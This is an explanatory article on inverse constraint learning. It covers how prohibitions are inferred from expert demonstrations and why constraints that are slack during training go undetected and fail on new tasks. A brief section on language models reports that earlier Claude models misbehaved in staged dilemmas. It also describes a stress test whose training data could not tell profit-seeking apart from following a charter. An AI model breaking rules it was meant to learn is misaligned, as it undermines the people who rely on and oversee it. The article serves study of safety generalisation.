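# When learned prohibitions fail on new tasks that make them binding

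## How an agent learns a prohibition, and what makes one binding

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent must not do from examples of acceptable behaviour. Much of the work concerns robots and automated vehicles, which operate among people who follow many unwritten rules. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. The robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, but someone who asks for toast will not think to mention plates. A robot that learned the rule by watching people in the kitchen could follow it on jobs nobody had shown it.

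That only works if the examples contain evidence of the rule. People who make toast have no reason to break plates, so recordings of them look the same whether or not they care about the plates. A robot with nothing else to learn from may behave well on every job that resembles making toast, then smash a plate on the first job where smashing one saves time. The same difficulty arises for any agent that learns prohibitions from examples, including language models.

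### Tasks, policies and constraints

The usual mathematical description of such an agent is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state of the world, and rules called the dynamics determine the next state, often with an element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A task is a goal expressed as a reward function, so making toast and washing up in the same kitchen are two tasks with the same states and dynamics but different rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A demonstration is a recorded run of an expert doing a task while respecting the prohibitions.

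Prohibitions enter through an extension called the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. It adds a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a threshold d on the expected total cost. The agent's problem is then to choose a policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

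Here r is the reward, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Policies that satisfy the condition are feasible, and the agent picks the feasible policy with the highest expected reward, even if an infeasible policy would get more.

The threshold sets how strict the rule is. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish hard constraints, where the threshold equals the lowest possible cost (usually zero), from soft ones, where it is higher. Under a soft constraint, an agent may occasionally do something very costly, as long as this is rare enough to keep the expected total cost below the threshold. A hard constraint can also be a list of forbidden state-action pairs, as in Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement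 Learning* (2019). They give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit might rule out every state above 100 km/h and a weak engine might rule out the highest accelerations, and the notation represents these legal and physical limits in the same way.

A policy's occupancy measure records how often, in expectation, the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of occupancy times reward, and its expected cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. If a policy never enters a state, its occupancy there is zero, so any cost the constraint assigns to that state adds nothing to the policy's expected cost.

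### When a constraint binds

An agent walks to a goal across ground divided into patches. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each step subtracts 1, and there is no discounting. A hard constraint forbids the agent from entering one patch, X. Three tasks, A, B and C, differ only in where the goal is. The expert demonstrates task A, task B or both, and the agent meets task C only after training.

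| Task | Around X | Through X | Cost of compliance | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 steps, reward 6 | 6 steps, reward 4 | 0 | slack |
| B | 6 steps, reward 4 | 5 steps, reward 5 | 1 | binding |
| C | 8 steps, reward 2 | 3 steps, reward 7 | 5 | binding |

The cost of compliance is the best reward available on a task when the agent ignores the constraint, minus the best available when the agent obeys it. It cannot be negative, because ignoring a rule never removes an option. A constraint is binding on a task when the cost of compliance is above zero, and slack otherwise. The prohibition is slack on task A, where crossing X takes two extra steps and the agent would avoid it even if it were allowed. It is binding on task C, where obeying loses the agent 5 of the 7 available points. The prohibition is the same on all three tasks, so whether a constraint binds depends on the task. It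 also depends on the dynamics, since a new bridge or a locked gate would change the path lengths.

For prohibitions with a threshold of zero, comparing rewards is a better test of whether a constraint is binding than the one textbooks on optimisation often use, which is whether the best solution sits exactly on the limit. With a threshold of zero, every obedient route has a cost of exactly zero and so sits on the limit, including the route on A where the rule makes no difference. Kim and colleagues use a version of the reward comparison when they say that an expert's policy saturates a constraint if some other policy would earn more than the expert does.

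Optimisation theory offers a second way to see the difference. A standard method for solving constrained problems replaces the reward r with r − λc, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts λ until the agent keeps to the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues read λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. If one crossing of X counts as a cost of 1, λ = 0 is enough on A, but λ has to reach 1 on B and 5 on C before crossing stops being worthwhile. These values are the same as the costs of compliance. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) states the general rule, known as complementary slackness. The multiplier is zero whenever the cost is strictly below its limit, so it can be positive only when the cost is exactly at the limit. The rule also allows the multiplier to be zero when the cost is at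 the limit, as it is on A.

### Inferring the constraint from an expert

So far the agent has known the constraint. In inverse constraint learning it knows the task's reward function and has the expert's demonstrations, and it must work out the constraint. Most methods do this in a loop, which Kim and colleagues set up as a game between a policy and a constraint:

1. Start from a candidate constraint, which may forbid nothing at all.
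2. Find a policy that earns as much reward as possible while respecting the candidate. This step is ordinary constrained reinforcement learning: the algorithm trains a policy on r − λc, raises λ if the policy's cost is too high, and lowers it if there is room to spare.
3. Compare the policy's behaviour with the expert's.
4. Choose a new candidate that puts as much cost as possible on what the policy did and as little as possible on what the expert did.
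5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the policy behaves like the expert or after a fixed number of rounds.

Implementations differ mostly in steps 3 and 4. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the constraint as a classifier that learns to distinguish the states the policy visits from those the expert visits. Scobee and Sastry assume that the probability of an expert taking a route grows exponentially with its reward, and they look for the constraint that rules out the routes with the highest total probability while allowing every demonstration. A constraint that blocks only unlikely routes scores badly because it barely raises the probability of the demonstrations.

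On task B the loop needs two rounds. With nothing forbidden, the best route crosses X, takes 5 steps and earns 5. The expert took 6 steps and earned 4. The expert's route does not cross X, so the new candidate forbids X (and perhaps some neighbouring patches that the expert also did not cross). The best remaining route goes around X in 6 steps, as the expert did, and the loop stops.

Step 4 relies on the inference that an expert who passes up reward must have had a reason. Zhang and colleagues prove a precise version. Suppose the expert's run earns the most reward the constraint allows, and another sequence of actions from the same starting point would earn more, counting what could be earned legally afterwards. Then that sequence must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert's run would not have been the best. Their method uses this result to generate examples of violations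 without anyone having to break the constraint. It makes small random changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results with a learned model of the dynamics, and treats the changes that earn more reward as violations.

The proof depends heavily on the expert being optimal. If an expert took the long way round on B out of habit, the recording would be the same and the loop would still forbid X. Zhang and colleagues do not expect the assumption to hold exactly in practice, and they treat higher reward as a sign of a violation, not proof of one. A learner that averages over many runs can probably tolerate experts who are slightly inefficient. Experts who share a habit are a harder case, because averaging does not remove it.

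On task A, the best route with nothing forbidden goes around X in 4 steps, which is the route the expert took. With no difference to explain, the loop stops in the first round with an empty constraint. The loop has worked correctly, because "X is forbidden" and "X is useless" predict the same recording. In both cases the expert's occupancy of X is zero, so the cost of X drops out of every sum the algorithm computes. An agent that learns only from task A therefore cannot tell the two apart, even with more recordings of the same kind. On task C, it takes the 3-step route through X.

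### How this differs from learning a reward or copying the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, also starts from demonstrations but infers the reward function. It too proposes a candidate, trains a policy on it and compares the result with the expert, but it trains the policy without a constraint. Inverse constraint learning usually takes the reward as given because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behaviour, and fixing the reward removes much of the ambiguity. Fixing the reward also makes the learned constraint reusable. The tasks share the constraint, so on a new task the agent can keep it and swap in the new reward. However, someone has to write down the rewards of the training tasks, which is easy for walking to a goal but much harder for good driving.

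Imitation learning copies the expert's behaviour directly. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the agent learns which action the expert took in each state and does the same. Small errors can take it into states the expert never visited, where it has no example to copy, and the errors then accumulate. Liu and colleagues add that a copied policy is hard to move to an environment with different dynamics. Kim and colleagues require only that the agent be at least as safe as the expert, and let it earn more reward if it can. All three approaches would learn from the same recordings, so none of them helps an agent that has only seen task A.

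### Language models

Language models also acquire prohibitions from examples and feedback, usually without a separately represented constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training. The model first learns from good answers, a second model learns which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly, so everything is combined into one reward. A method called Safe RLHF is an exception, with a separate cost model and a ceiling on expected cost. Models learn written rules through training data as well. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few "hard constraints", and Claude helps turn the document into example conversations and rankings of responses. *Teaching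 Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the misconduct of earlier Claude models in staged dilemmas to gaps in safety training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) includes a close counterpart of task A. Its models were trained to assign ships to trade routes using examples in which the most profitable choice also obeyed a written charter, so the examples were consistent with either seeking profit or following the charter.

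### Ways for the transfer to fail

Several agents can take the same four steps on task A and then act differently on task C. One of them never learned the prohibition, and it crosses X because crossing earns a reward of 7 and going around earns 2. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) warn of policies like this, which favour states of doubtful safety because the expected reward there is high.

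Another agent has learned something that happened to agree with the prohibition during training, such as a fixed penalty of 2 for entering X. That penalty is large enough to keep the agent out of X on B, but too small on C. This agent is harder to catch because it passes a test on B, even though the constraint binds there.

A third agent has learned the prohibition too broadly and avoids all ground that the expert never walked on. If the 8-step detour on C crosses new ground, this agent stays where it is and earns nothing, although the detour is legal and worth 2. Kim and colleagues call such constraints overly conservative and regard them as the typical outcome of learning from a single task. The agent breaks no rule, but it is not much use on a new task, so its owner will be tempted to loosen the constraint by hand.

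## Why a slack constraint leaves no trace in demonstrations

The learner on task A inferred an empty constraint because the expert behaved exactly as it would have without the prohibition. The same is true of an optimal expert on every task where the constraint is slack, so the learner infers an empty constraint there too. Even on tasks where the constraint binds, the learner usually recovers only part of it.

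### Removing a constraint that has no price

Expected reward and cost are sums over occupancies, so the agent can search for the best occupancy measure instead of the best policy. The reward, the cost limit and the equations that tie occupancies to the dynamics are then all linear. In such a linear problem, there is a multiplier λ for which the best feasible policy also maximizes the total of r − λc over all policies, including infeasible ones. If λ = 0 works, the best feasible policy maximizes r over all policies, so removing the constraint would not let the agent get a higher reward.

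Complementary slackness forces the penalty λ to zero when the expected cost is strictly below its limit. Under a hard limit, an obedient policy's expected cost is never below the limit, so we have to check which penalties keep the agent out of X. On task A, going around X earns 6 and going through it earns 4 − λ. Any penalty from zero upwards keeps the agent out, and so would a bonus of less than 2 for entering. The penalty must be at least 1 on task B and at least 5 on task C. The constraint is slack when a penalty of zero is enough, as on task A, so a demonstration of that task is equally compatible with a penalty of zero and a penalty of a million.

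The argument depends on every locally optimal solution also being globally optimal. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, state the usual condition. If the objective and constraints are convex, and some option satisfies every constraint with room to spare, a solution is optimal if and only if it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that includes complementary slackness. Linear problems do not need such an option, which matters here because no policy can have a cost strictly below a limit of zero.

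Path planning is often a nonconvex problem. Suppose a walker crosses a river by the far bridge because the near one is closed. Small changes to her path do not shorten it, and the path does not touch the closed bridge, so a method that tests only small changes gives the closure a multiplier of zero. But opening the near bridge would change her best path. A zero multiplier therefore does not show that a constraint is slack unless the calculation covers all the alternatives, as the one with occupancy measures does.

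Ties are a smaller complication. Removing a slack constraint leaves the expert's behaviour optimal, but behaviour that the constraint excluded may be equally good. If both routes on task A had taken 4 steps, complying would still add no steps, but an agent without the constraint might take either route.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers the related case where the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. It describes all the rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. Some differ from the true reward only by potential shaping, which changes when the agent receives credit but not which policy is best. The others add non-negative multiples of the gradients of the active constraints, those exactly at their limits. An expert held back by an active constraint would behave the same whether she wanted the forbidden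 thing a little or a great deal. Inactive constraints add no such term, because they did not affect what the expert did.

Ahmadi and colleagues show why more recordings of the same task do not help when the constraints are known and the objective is not. They study repeated, noisy observations of a single decision, such as a patient's daily diet. With K observations, the error in their estimate of the decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. But when the problem is linear and the decision is its only optimum, the set of objectives that would explain the decision does not shrink.

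### Which actions receive a prohibition

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this means for individual actions. They call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. Their lemma sorts actions by reward advantage, the change in expected total reward if the agent takes the action once and then follows the expert's policy, compared with following that policy from the start.

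| Kind of action | Taken by the expert? | Reward advantage | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | yes | any | same as the expert's |
| Constraint-violating | no | above zero | higher than the expert's |
| Non-critical | no | zero or below | no higher than the expert's |

The lemma applies to hard constraints, and to soft ones if the expert's policy is deterministic. Under a hard constraint, the expert's cost is zero, so any action consistent with the expert's policy must also have zero cost. An action that would have earned more reward must have some cost, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

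Soft constraints need an extra step, since the expert might have had some of her cost budget left. Yue and colleagues show that an optimal expert who leaves a higher-reward action unused must have used up her budget. For example, if the rule on task B allowed one crossing of X in every ten runs, an expert who never crossed would not be optimal, because she could raise her average reward from 4 to 4.1 by crossing in a tenth of her runs. The example also shows that assuming a deterministic expert is restrictive, because the best policy under a soft limit often involves some randomness.

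Slack constraints go undetected on non-critical actions. The proof for hard constraints shows that any cost on such an action, from zero to the maximum, leaves the expert's policy optimal. The learner assigns zero only because Yue and colleagues define the feasible set to include as few prohibited actions as possible. This choice is common, and *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general goal of these algorithms as finding the smallest set of constraints that best explains the expert's data. A cost of zero on a non-critical action is therefore a convention for handling missing evidence, and other learners follow different conventions.

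According to the informal explanation that accompanies the lemma, a route that earns as much as the expert's without overlapping it must break the constraint. Under the lemma itself, tied actions are non-critical. This more cautious choice seems better, because an expert with two equally good legal routes may pick either one.

The reward advantage depends on the task, so a new task can move an action to a different row of the table. Suppose the routes around and through X separate at the agent's first step. The step towards X has an advantage of 4 − 6 = −2 on task A, which makes it non-critical. Its advantage is 5 − 4 = +1 on task B and 7 − 2 = +5 on task C, so it is constraint-violating on both. An expert demonstrating C would reveal the prohibition, but an agent trained only on A still assigns X a cost of zero.

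Training on several tasks protects the agent from every action that was constraint-violating on at least one of them. An action that was non-critical on all of them still has no cost, however many tasks there were. Changing the dynamics can have the same effect as changing the reward, since a shorter way out of X would also raise the advantage of entering it. Yue and colleagues leave to future work the question of how well constraint information transfers.

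### Real constraints that the learner never found

The gap appears in the experiments that Yue and colleagues ran to test their exploration methods. They built four seven-by-seven grids, each with its own set of forbidden cells. An agent started in one corner and could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, but 5% of its moves sent it in a random direction. Reaching the target earned a reward of 1, and entering a forbidden cell had a cost of 1. The learner did not know which cells were forbidden, but as it explored, it could observe what the expert would do in each cell it visited.

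Yue and colleagues compared six ways of exploring, from random movement to two methods of their own. They measured the learned policy's reward and cost, and scored the overlap between the learned constraint and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The policies gradually approached the expert's performance. But in Gridworlds 2 and 4 the overlap levelled off below 1, and the maps of the learned constraint show only a fraction of the forbidden cells. The missing cells offered no route to higher reward, so forbidding them did not change the expert's best behaviour.

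The learner could see the expert's choices in states it had reached by itself, which gave it more information than recordings alone would. This did not reveal the missing cells, because the expert had no reason to enter them from any relevant state. More samples would not have revealed them either. Yue and colleagues prove sample bounds for how accurately the learner recovers the smallest sufficient constraint, which excludes these cells by definition.

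Someone who evaluated the learned policy only on its training task would also have found little wrong with it, because its reward and cost were close to the expert's. The experimenters could see the error only because they had placed the forbidden cells themselves and could compare the maps. Most applications have no such map, which is why people use inverse constraint learning.

### How much of a forbidden region the learner can be sure of

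Even when a constraint binds, demonstrations may show that something is forbidden without showing exactly what. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) studies this problem for robot tasks that share one unsafe region. Each task minimises a quantity such as path length, so a shorter path corresponds to a higher reward. As in Zhang and colleagues' proof, if a demonstration is optimal, every shorter path that the robot could physically follow between the same start and goal must enter the unsafe region. The algorithm samples such paths and looks for an unsafe region that touches all of them and none of the demonstrations.

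A safe demonstration tells the learner much more than an unsafe path, because every state on a safe demonstration must be safe, while an unsafe path shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. Chou and colleagues measure the difference with the version space, the set of all constraints consistent with the demonstrations. A grid of 25 cells, each either safe or unsafe, has 2²⁵ possible constraints. If an unsafe path has five cells and its start and end are already known to be safe, any of the other three might be forbidden. The path rules out only the constraints in which all three are safe, which are one eighth of those still possible. If the path differs from a safe demonstration in just one cell, that cell must be forbidden, and the path rules out half of the constraints still possible.

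This leads to a limit on what anyone can learn with certainty, if there are no assumptions about the shape of the region. Suppose the robot moves at most a distance Δx in each step. Chou and colleagues prove that the states a learner can be certain are unsafe all lie in the outermost layer of the unsafe region, no more than Δx from its edge. The proof has three steps:

1. To be certain that a particular state on an unsafe path is forbidden, the learner must already know that all the other states on the path are safe.
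2. The states immediately before and after it are therefore safe, and each is at most Δx away.
3. A forbidden state within Δx of a safe state is also within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region.

For a forbidden square ten metres wide and steps of at most one metre, the layer is one metre deep. The inner square is eight metres wide, so no number of demonstrations can show that those 64 of the 100 square metres are forbidden. In continuous time the steps become arbitrarily small, and the layer shrinks to the square's edge.

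A robot with the same maximum step cannot reach the unknown interior without first landing on the outer layer, so knowing the whole layer would be enough to keep it out. A faster robot could jump over the layer, so keeping it out would also require knowing the interior.

The layer is also only an upper limit on what a learner can recover, and the learner may recover much less. When the task is to find the shortest path, a straight stretch of a demonstration gives no information about what lies beside it, because no detour through the neighbouring states could be shorter. Chou and colleagues' method therefore could not identify parts of the unsafe region next to long straight edges. Robots that are harder to steer cause a similar problem. If the dynamics allow only one way to get from one state to the next, the learner has no alternative path to compare.

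A demonstration can establish that any safe state is safe by passing through it, but it can establish that a state is forbidden only if entering that state would have helped with the task.

### From 33 million candidates to three

Chou and colleagues illustrate these limits with a five-by-five grid, where the agent can move in eight directions and has to find the shortest path from a start to a goal. The unsafe region is U-shaped. For each of four demonstrations, they listed every shorter path between its start and its goal. They then counted the unsafe regions that were still possible.

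| Demonstrations | Candidates left, using safe runs only | Candidates left, using safe runs and shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The count in the safe-runs column halves with each newly visited cell. After four demonstrations the expert has visited 17 cells. The other eight could each be safe or unsafe, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 candidates. Safe runs alone cannot reduce this number without visiting more cells, and they never rule out the candidate in which nothing is forbidden. A demonstration of a task where the constraint is slack can rule out candidates only by visiting new cells, because there are no shorter paths to add as evidence.

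The shorter paths make a large difference, mostly in the early demonstrations. From the second demonstration onwards, both columns fall by a factor of four each time, which is the drop that two newly visited cells would produce by themselves. A simple interpretation fits these numbers. After two demonstrations, 12 cells were unvisited. Six of them had to be unsafe, at least one of another two had to be unsafe, and the other four could be either safe or unsafe, which gives 3 × 2⁴ = 48 candidates. The last two demonstrations then visited those four cells and showed that they were safe. If this is right, the later demonstrations gave the learner no new information about which cells were unsafe.

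The three remaining candidates differ only in which of two cells they treat as unsafe: the first, the second, or both. Both are in fact unsafe, but for any start and goal, every shorter path that passes through one also passes through the other. The demonstrations therefore imply only that at least one of the two cells is unsafe, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not separate the candidates.

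This uncertainty is almost harmless as long as every task asks for the shortest path and going through just one of the cells never shortens the route. An agent that believes the wrong candidate then gains nothing by entering the cell it takes to be safe, although it might do so when two paths tie. A task with a different kind of reward, such as collecting an object from one of the two cells, would make the three candidates lead to different behaviour. Which mistakes matter therefore depends on the tasks the agent will face, not only on how many candidates are left.

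### When exact recovery is possible

In other cases, the learner can recover a constraint completely. Suppose a robot on a straight track has to stop as close as possible to a target without going past the 5-metre mark. If the target is at 3 metres, the robot stops there, and the limit could be anywhere from 3 metres upwards. If the target is at 7 metres, the robot stops at 5, and a learner that knows the target can infer that something kept the robot from going further and that the limit is 5 metres.

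*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) proves a version of this for affine constraints, which cap a weighted sum of the state variables. In two dimensions, the boundary of such a constraint is a straight line, so two points on it are enough to determine it. With n state variables, the learner needs n linearly independent states at which the constraint is exactly at its limit. It can then find the weights by solving a system of linear equations.

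For example, suppose the rule is ax + by ≤ 6, with a and b unknown, and the learner knows the expert was at the limit at (3, 0) and (0, 2). Then 3a = 6 and 2b = 6, so the rule is 2x + 3y ≤ 6. States away from the limit show which side of the line is allowed. If the 6 is also unknown, the learner can recover all three numbers up to a common scale, which still determines the same line.

Papadimitriou and Li acknowledge that the result needs strong assumptions. The learner must know in advance how many constraints there are and which states are at the limit of each. This is most of what one would use the demonstrations to find out, and on a task where the constraint is slack, there may be no such states to identify.

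Papadimitriou and Li search for constraints and multipliers that come as close as possible to satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Their tasks are convex, with linear dynamics and quadratic objectives. If the constraint is slack, the expert's path satisfies the conditions with every multiplier at zero. Any line that has the demonstrations on its permitted side then fits equally well, so the search has no basis for choosing one. The algorithm adds constraints one at a time until the fit stops improving, and in its standard form it always adds at least one. If the true constraint is slack in the demonstrations, the algorithm would therefore return a limit that the data do not support.

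Papadimitriou and Li chose the starting points in their experiments so that the expert would encounter the constraints often enough, and they warn that the results can be inaccurate otherwise. Their good results are evidence that the method works when constraints bind, but little evidence of how well it would work on demonstrations not selected this way.

### What changes when the expert is not optimal

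All of these arguments assume, as Zhang and colleagues' proof does, that the expert is optimal. Chou and colleagues assume only a limit on her inefficiency. If her path is at most a fraction δ longer than the shortest safe one, only paths shorter than her path's length divided by 1 + δ are certain to be unsafe.

It therefore matters how much longer the constraint makes the expert's route. On task B, the expert takes 6 steps and the route through X takes 5. The learner can conclude that the shorter route is forbidden only if δ is below 0.2, so an expert who might be 25% slower than necessary teaches it nothing about X. On task C, the routes take 8 and 3 steps, and the learner could draw the same conclusion even if the expert's path might be more than twice as long as necessary. A constraint that barely binds can therefore be as hard to learn from a careless expert as a slack one.

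A softer rule keeps some of the information. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues recorded people steering around a box and between trees. They treated any path with a cost below 90% of the human's as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability that a path was unsafe steadily to zero as its cost rose from 90% to 100%. The learned map of the unsafe region had the largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some labels were bound to be wrong.

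An expert's path may also be only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it, though a very different path might be better. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, prove that such experts can never reveal more forbidden states than experts who choose the best path overall. In one of their examples, two paths go around a rectangular obstacle. If the learner assumes that the paths are the best overall and that the obstacle is an axis-aligned rectangle, it can be certain that part of the interior is forbidden. If it assumes only that the paths are locally optimal, an infinitely thin wall explains them equally well, so it can't be certain that any area is forbidden.

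Uncertainty about the reward has a similar effect, because it is no longer clear which alternatives the expert should have preferred. In another example from the same paper, the learner recovers the constraint completely despite 20 unknown weights in the objective, all of which penalise longer paths. When only two weights are unknown but they can be negative, it learns nothing about the constraint, because the expert might have wanted a long path and would then have taken the same detour without the obstacle.

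Imperfect demonstrations can still work well when the constraints bind strongly. In the 2020 paper, a robot bartender had to carry a drink without spilling it, hitting the furniture or crowding the customer. Five suboptimal demonstrations by people in virtual reality were enough to correctly recover the safe and unsafe regions, including all 15 unknown parameters. The mathematical guarantee does not cover suboptimal demonstrations, because an expert's inefficiency has no general relationship to how badly she violates the optimality conditions.

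If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, demonstrations can provide evidence of even a slack constraint. Scobee and Sastry's model, in which the probability of a route grows exponentially with its reward, implies that an expert with no prohibition would sometimes take the worse route on task A. If she can only go around X for 6 or through it for 4, she would go through in about 12% of runs. Without the prohibition, fifty recordings with no crossing would have a probability of about 0.2%, so seeing them would be strong evidence that X is forbidden.

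The strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on how often the learner expects the expert to make mistakes. If the expert is twice as sensitive to differences in reward, she would cross X in fewer than 2% of runs even if nothing prohibited it, and fifty recordings with no crossing would have a probability of about 40%. The recordings are the same in both cases and contain no crossings, so the learner can't use them to estimate the rate of mistakes. It would have to get that rate elsewhere, such as from choices between routes that are both known to be legal.

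## What learners assume where the demonstrations are silent

Demonstrations do not reveal how often the expert makes mistakes, so the learner has to assume a rate. It also has to assume whether each state and action the evidence leaves open is allowed. An agent planning a route on task C must treat X as either allowed or forbidden, even if it has only seen task A. Some algorithms permit whatever the evidence does not rule out, some forbid whatever it does not show to be allowed, and others estimate an answer from similar examples. The choice often depends on a technical detail, such as a stopping rule or a threshold, but it determines what the agent does on C.

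### Permitting whatever the evidence does not rule out

Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that makes the recordings most probable. In their model, an expert never takes a route that the constraint C forbids, and takes an allowed route ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C).

An allowed route ξ has probability exp(R(ξ))/Z(C), where R(ξ) is the route's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of N independent recordings is the product of N such fractions. The recordings fix the numerators, so the choice of constraint affects only Z(C). Forbidding a route removes its term from the sum and makes every remaining route more probable, so the method rules out as much probability as the recordings allow.

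On task B, the expert goes around X for a reward of 4, although going through it would earn 5. If these are the only two routes and nothing is forbidden, the model predicts the detour in 27% of runs, so the probability that ten recorded runs all take it is about two in a million. If X is forbidden, that probability is 1.

Taken alone, this argument leads to a very strict constraint. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best choice is always to forbid everything missing from the recordings. Each extra prohibition takes a little probability away from unrecorded behavior, and no recording contradicts it. Kim and colleagues describe the same effect during training. Many algorithms deliberately keep the policy somewhat random, so it occasionally visits every reachable state, and the constraint then scores best by forbidding every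 state the expert did not visit.

Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding prohibitions one at a time and stopping early:

1. Start with no prohibitions. List simple candidates, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment.
2. For each candidate, calculate the share of runs that would include the forbidden item if only the prohibitions chosen so far applied.
3. Take the candidate with the largest share, ignoring any that a recording contradicts.
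4. Calculate how much closer this candidate would bring the predicted routes to the recorded ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match.
5. If the improvement is above a threshold, add the candidate and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and leave everything else permitted.

Scobee and Sastry prove that after two rounds this greedy procedure has removed at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair of candidates, and that the figure never falls below about 63% in later rounds. But these are probabilities of routes on the training task, so the guarantee does not cover places that only a new task would make attractive.

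Whether the algorithm forbids X depends on the threshold. On task A, the model predicts that an expert with no prohibition would cross X in 12% of runs, and forbidding X would improve the fit by 0.13. This is just above the threshold of 0.1 in Scobee and Sastry's main examples, so the algorithm would forbid X even though the constraint is slack. If the expert is twice as sensitive to reward, the improvement is only 0.02, so X stays permitted and the agent breaks the prohibition on task C. More recordings of the same route would not change either result, because the measure depends on the proportions of the routes, not their number.

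Scobee and Sastry's own gridworld contains a similar gap. Simulated experts travelled from the bottom left to the bottom right. Given 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and some forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an expert heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed. If the agent later had to go from the bottom right to the top left, the forbidden move would be the quickest.

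With a lower threshold, the algorithm would find more of the real prohibitions, but also more false ones. In a second example, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the middle of the obstacle but missed some of its cells, and marked three free cells as forbidden.

### Forbidding whatever the evidence does not clear

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach. Its algorithm, CoCoRL, allows only policies that match a weighted average of demonstrated ones. The method works even if we don't know what the experts were trying to achieve or whether they were good at it, as long as they were safe.

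CoCoRL describes a policy by its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals over a run of features such as driving too fast. The algorithm assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. This assumption is harmless in a small finite world, because the list of features can include the occupancy of every state-action pair.

Suppose two policies have expected costs of 2 and 4, and the limit is 5. An agent that tosses a coin before each run to choose between them has an expected cost of 3. Mixing two policies with weights w and 1 − w gives a cost of wJ₁ + (1 − w)J₂, which stays within the limit if J₁ and J₂ both do. The same holds for every constraint, so the true safe set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe points stays inside it.

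CoCoRL takes the convex hull of the demonstrated points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Any policy in the hull has the same feature expectations as some mixture of safe policies, so it has the same costs and is also safe. In practice, the learner estimates the feature expectations from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee is only that, with high probability, the cost exceeds the limit by at most a small amount.

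Suppose the first of two features is the expected number of seconds per trip that a driver spends above the speed limit, and the second is the expected number spent too close to another car. Three drivers have feature expectations of (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 4), and the convex hull of these points is a triangle.

| New policy | In the hull? | What the demonstrations imply |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2.5) | yes, halfway between (4, 1) and (1, 4) | safe |
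| (3, 3) | no | safe if each feature has its own limit of 4, unsafe if their sum has a limit of 5 |
| (4, 0) | no | safe under either of those rules, but not certain to be safe |
| (6, 1) | no | unsafe, if the drivers were optimal |

No learner could guarantee the safety of a set larger than the hull. For example, both rules in the table fit all three drivers, but one of them forbids the policy at (3, 3). Lindner and colleagues prove this in general by constructing a world in which the hull is the true safe set. All the demonstrations fit that world, and every policy outside the hull is unsafe in it.

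If the experts are optimal, the learner can also identify some policies that are certainly unsafe. Lindner and colleagues assume here that rewards are weighted sums of the same features, and that no expert's reward rates all the demonstrated policies equally. The driver at (4, 1) must have found her point at least as good as the other two, so moving from either of them to hers never lowers her reward. The point (6, 1) lies further along a combination of those two directions, so she would have preferred it if it were safe. It must therefore be unsafe. The learner can't tell whether policies such as (3, 3) are safe, and CoCoRL forbids them along with the unsafe ones.

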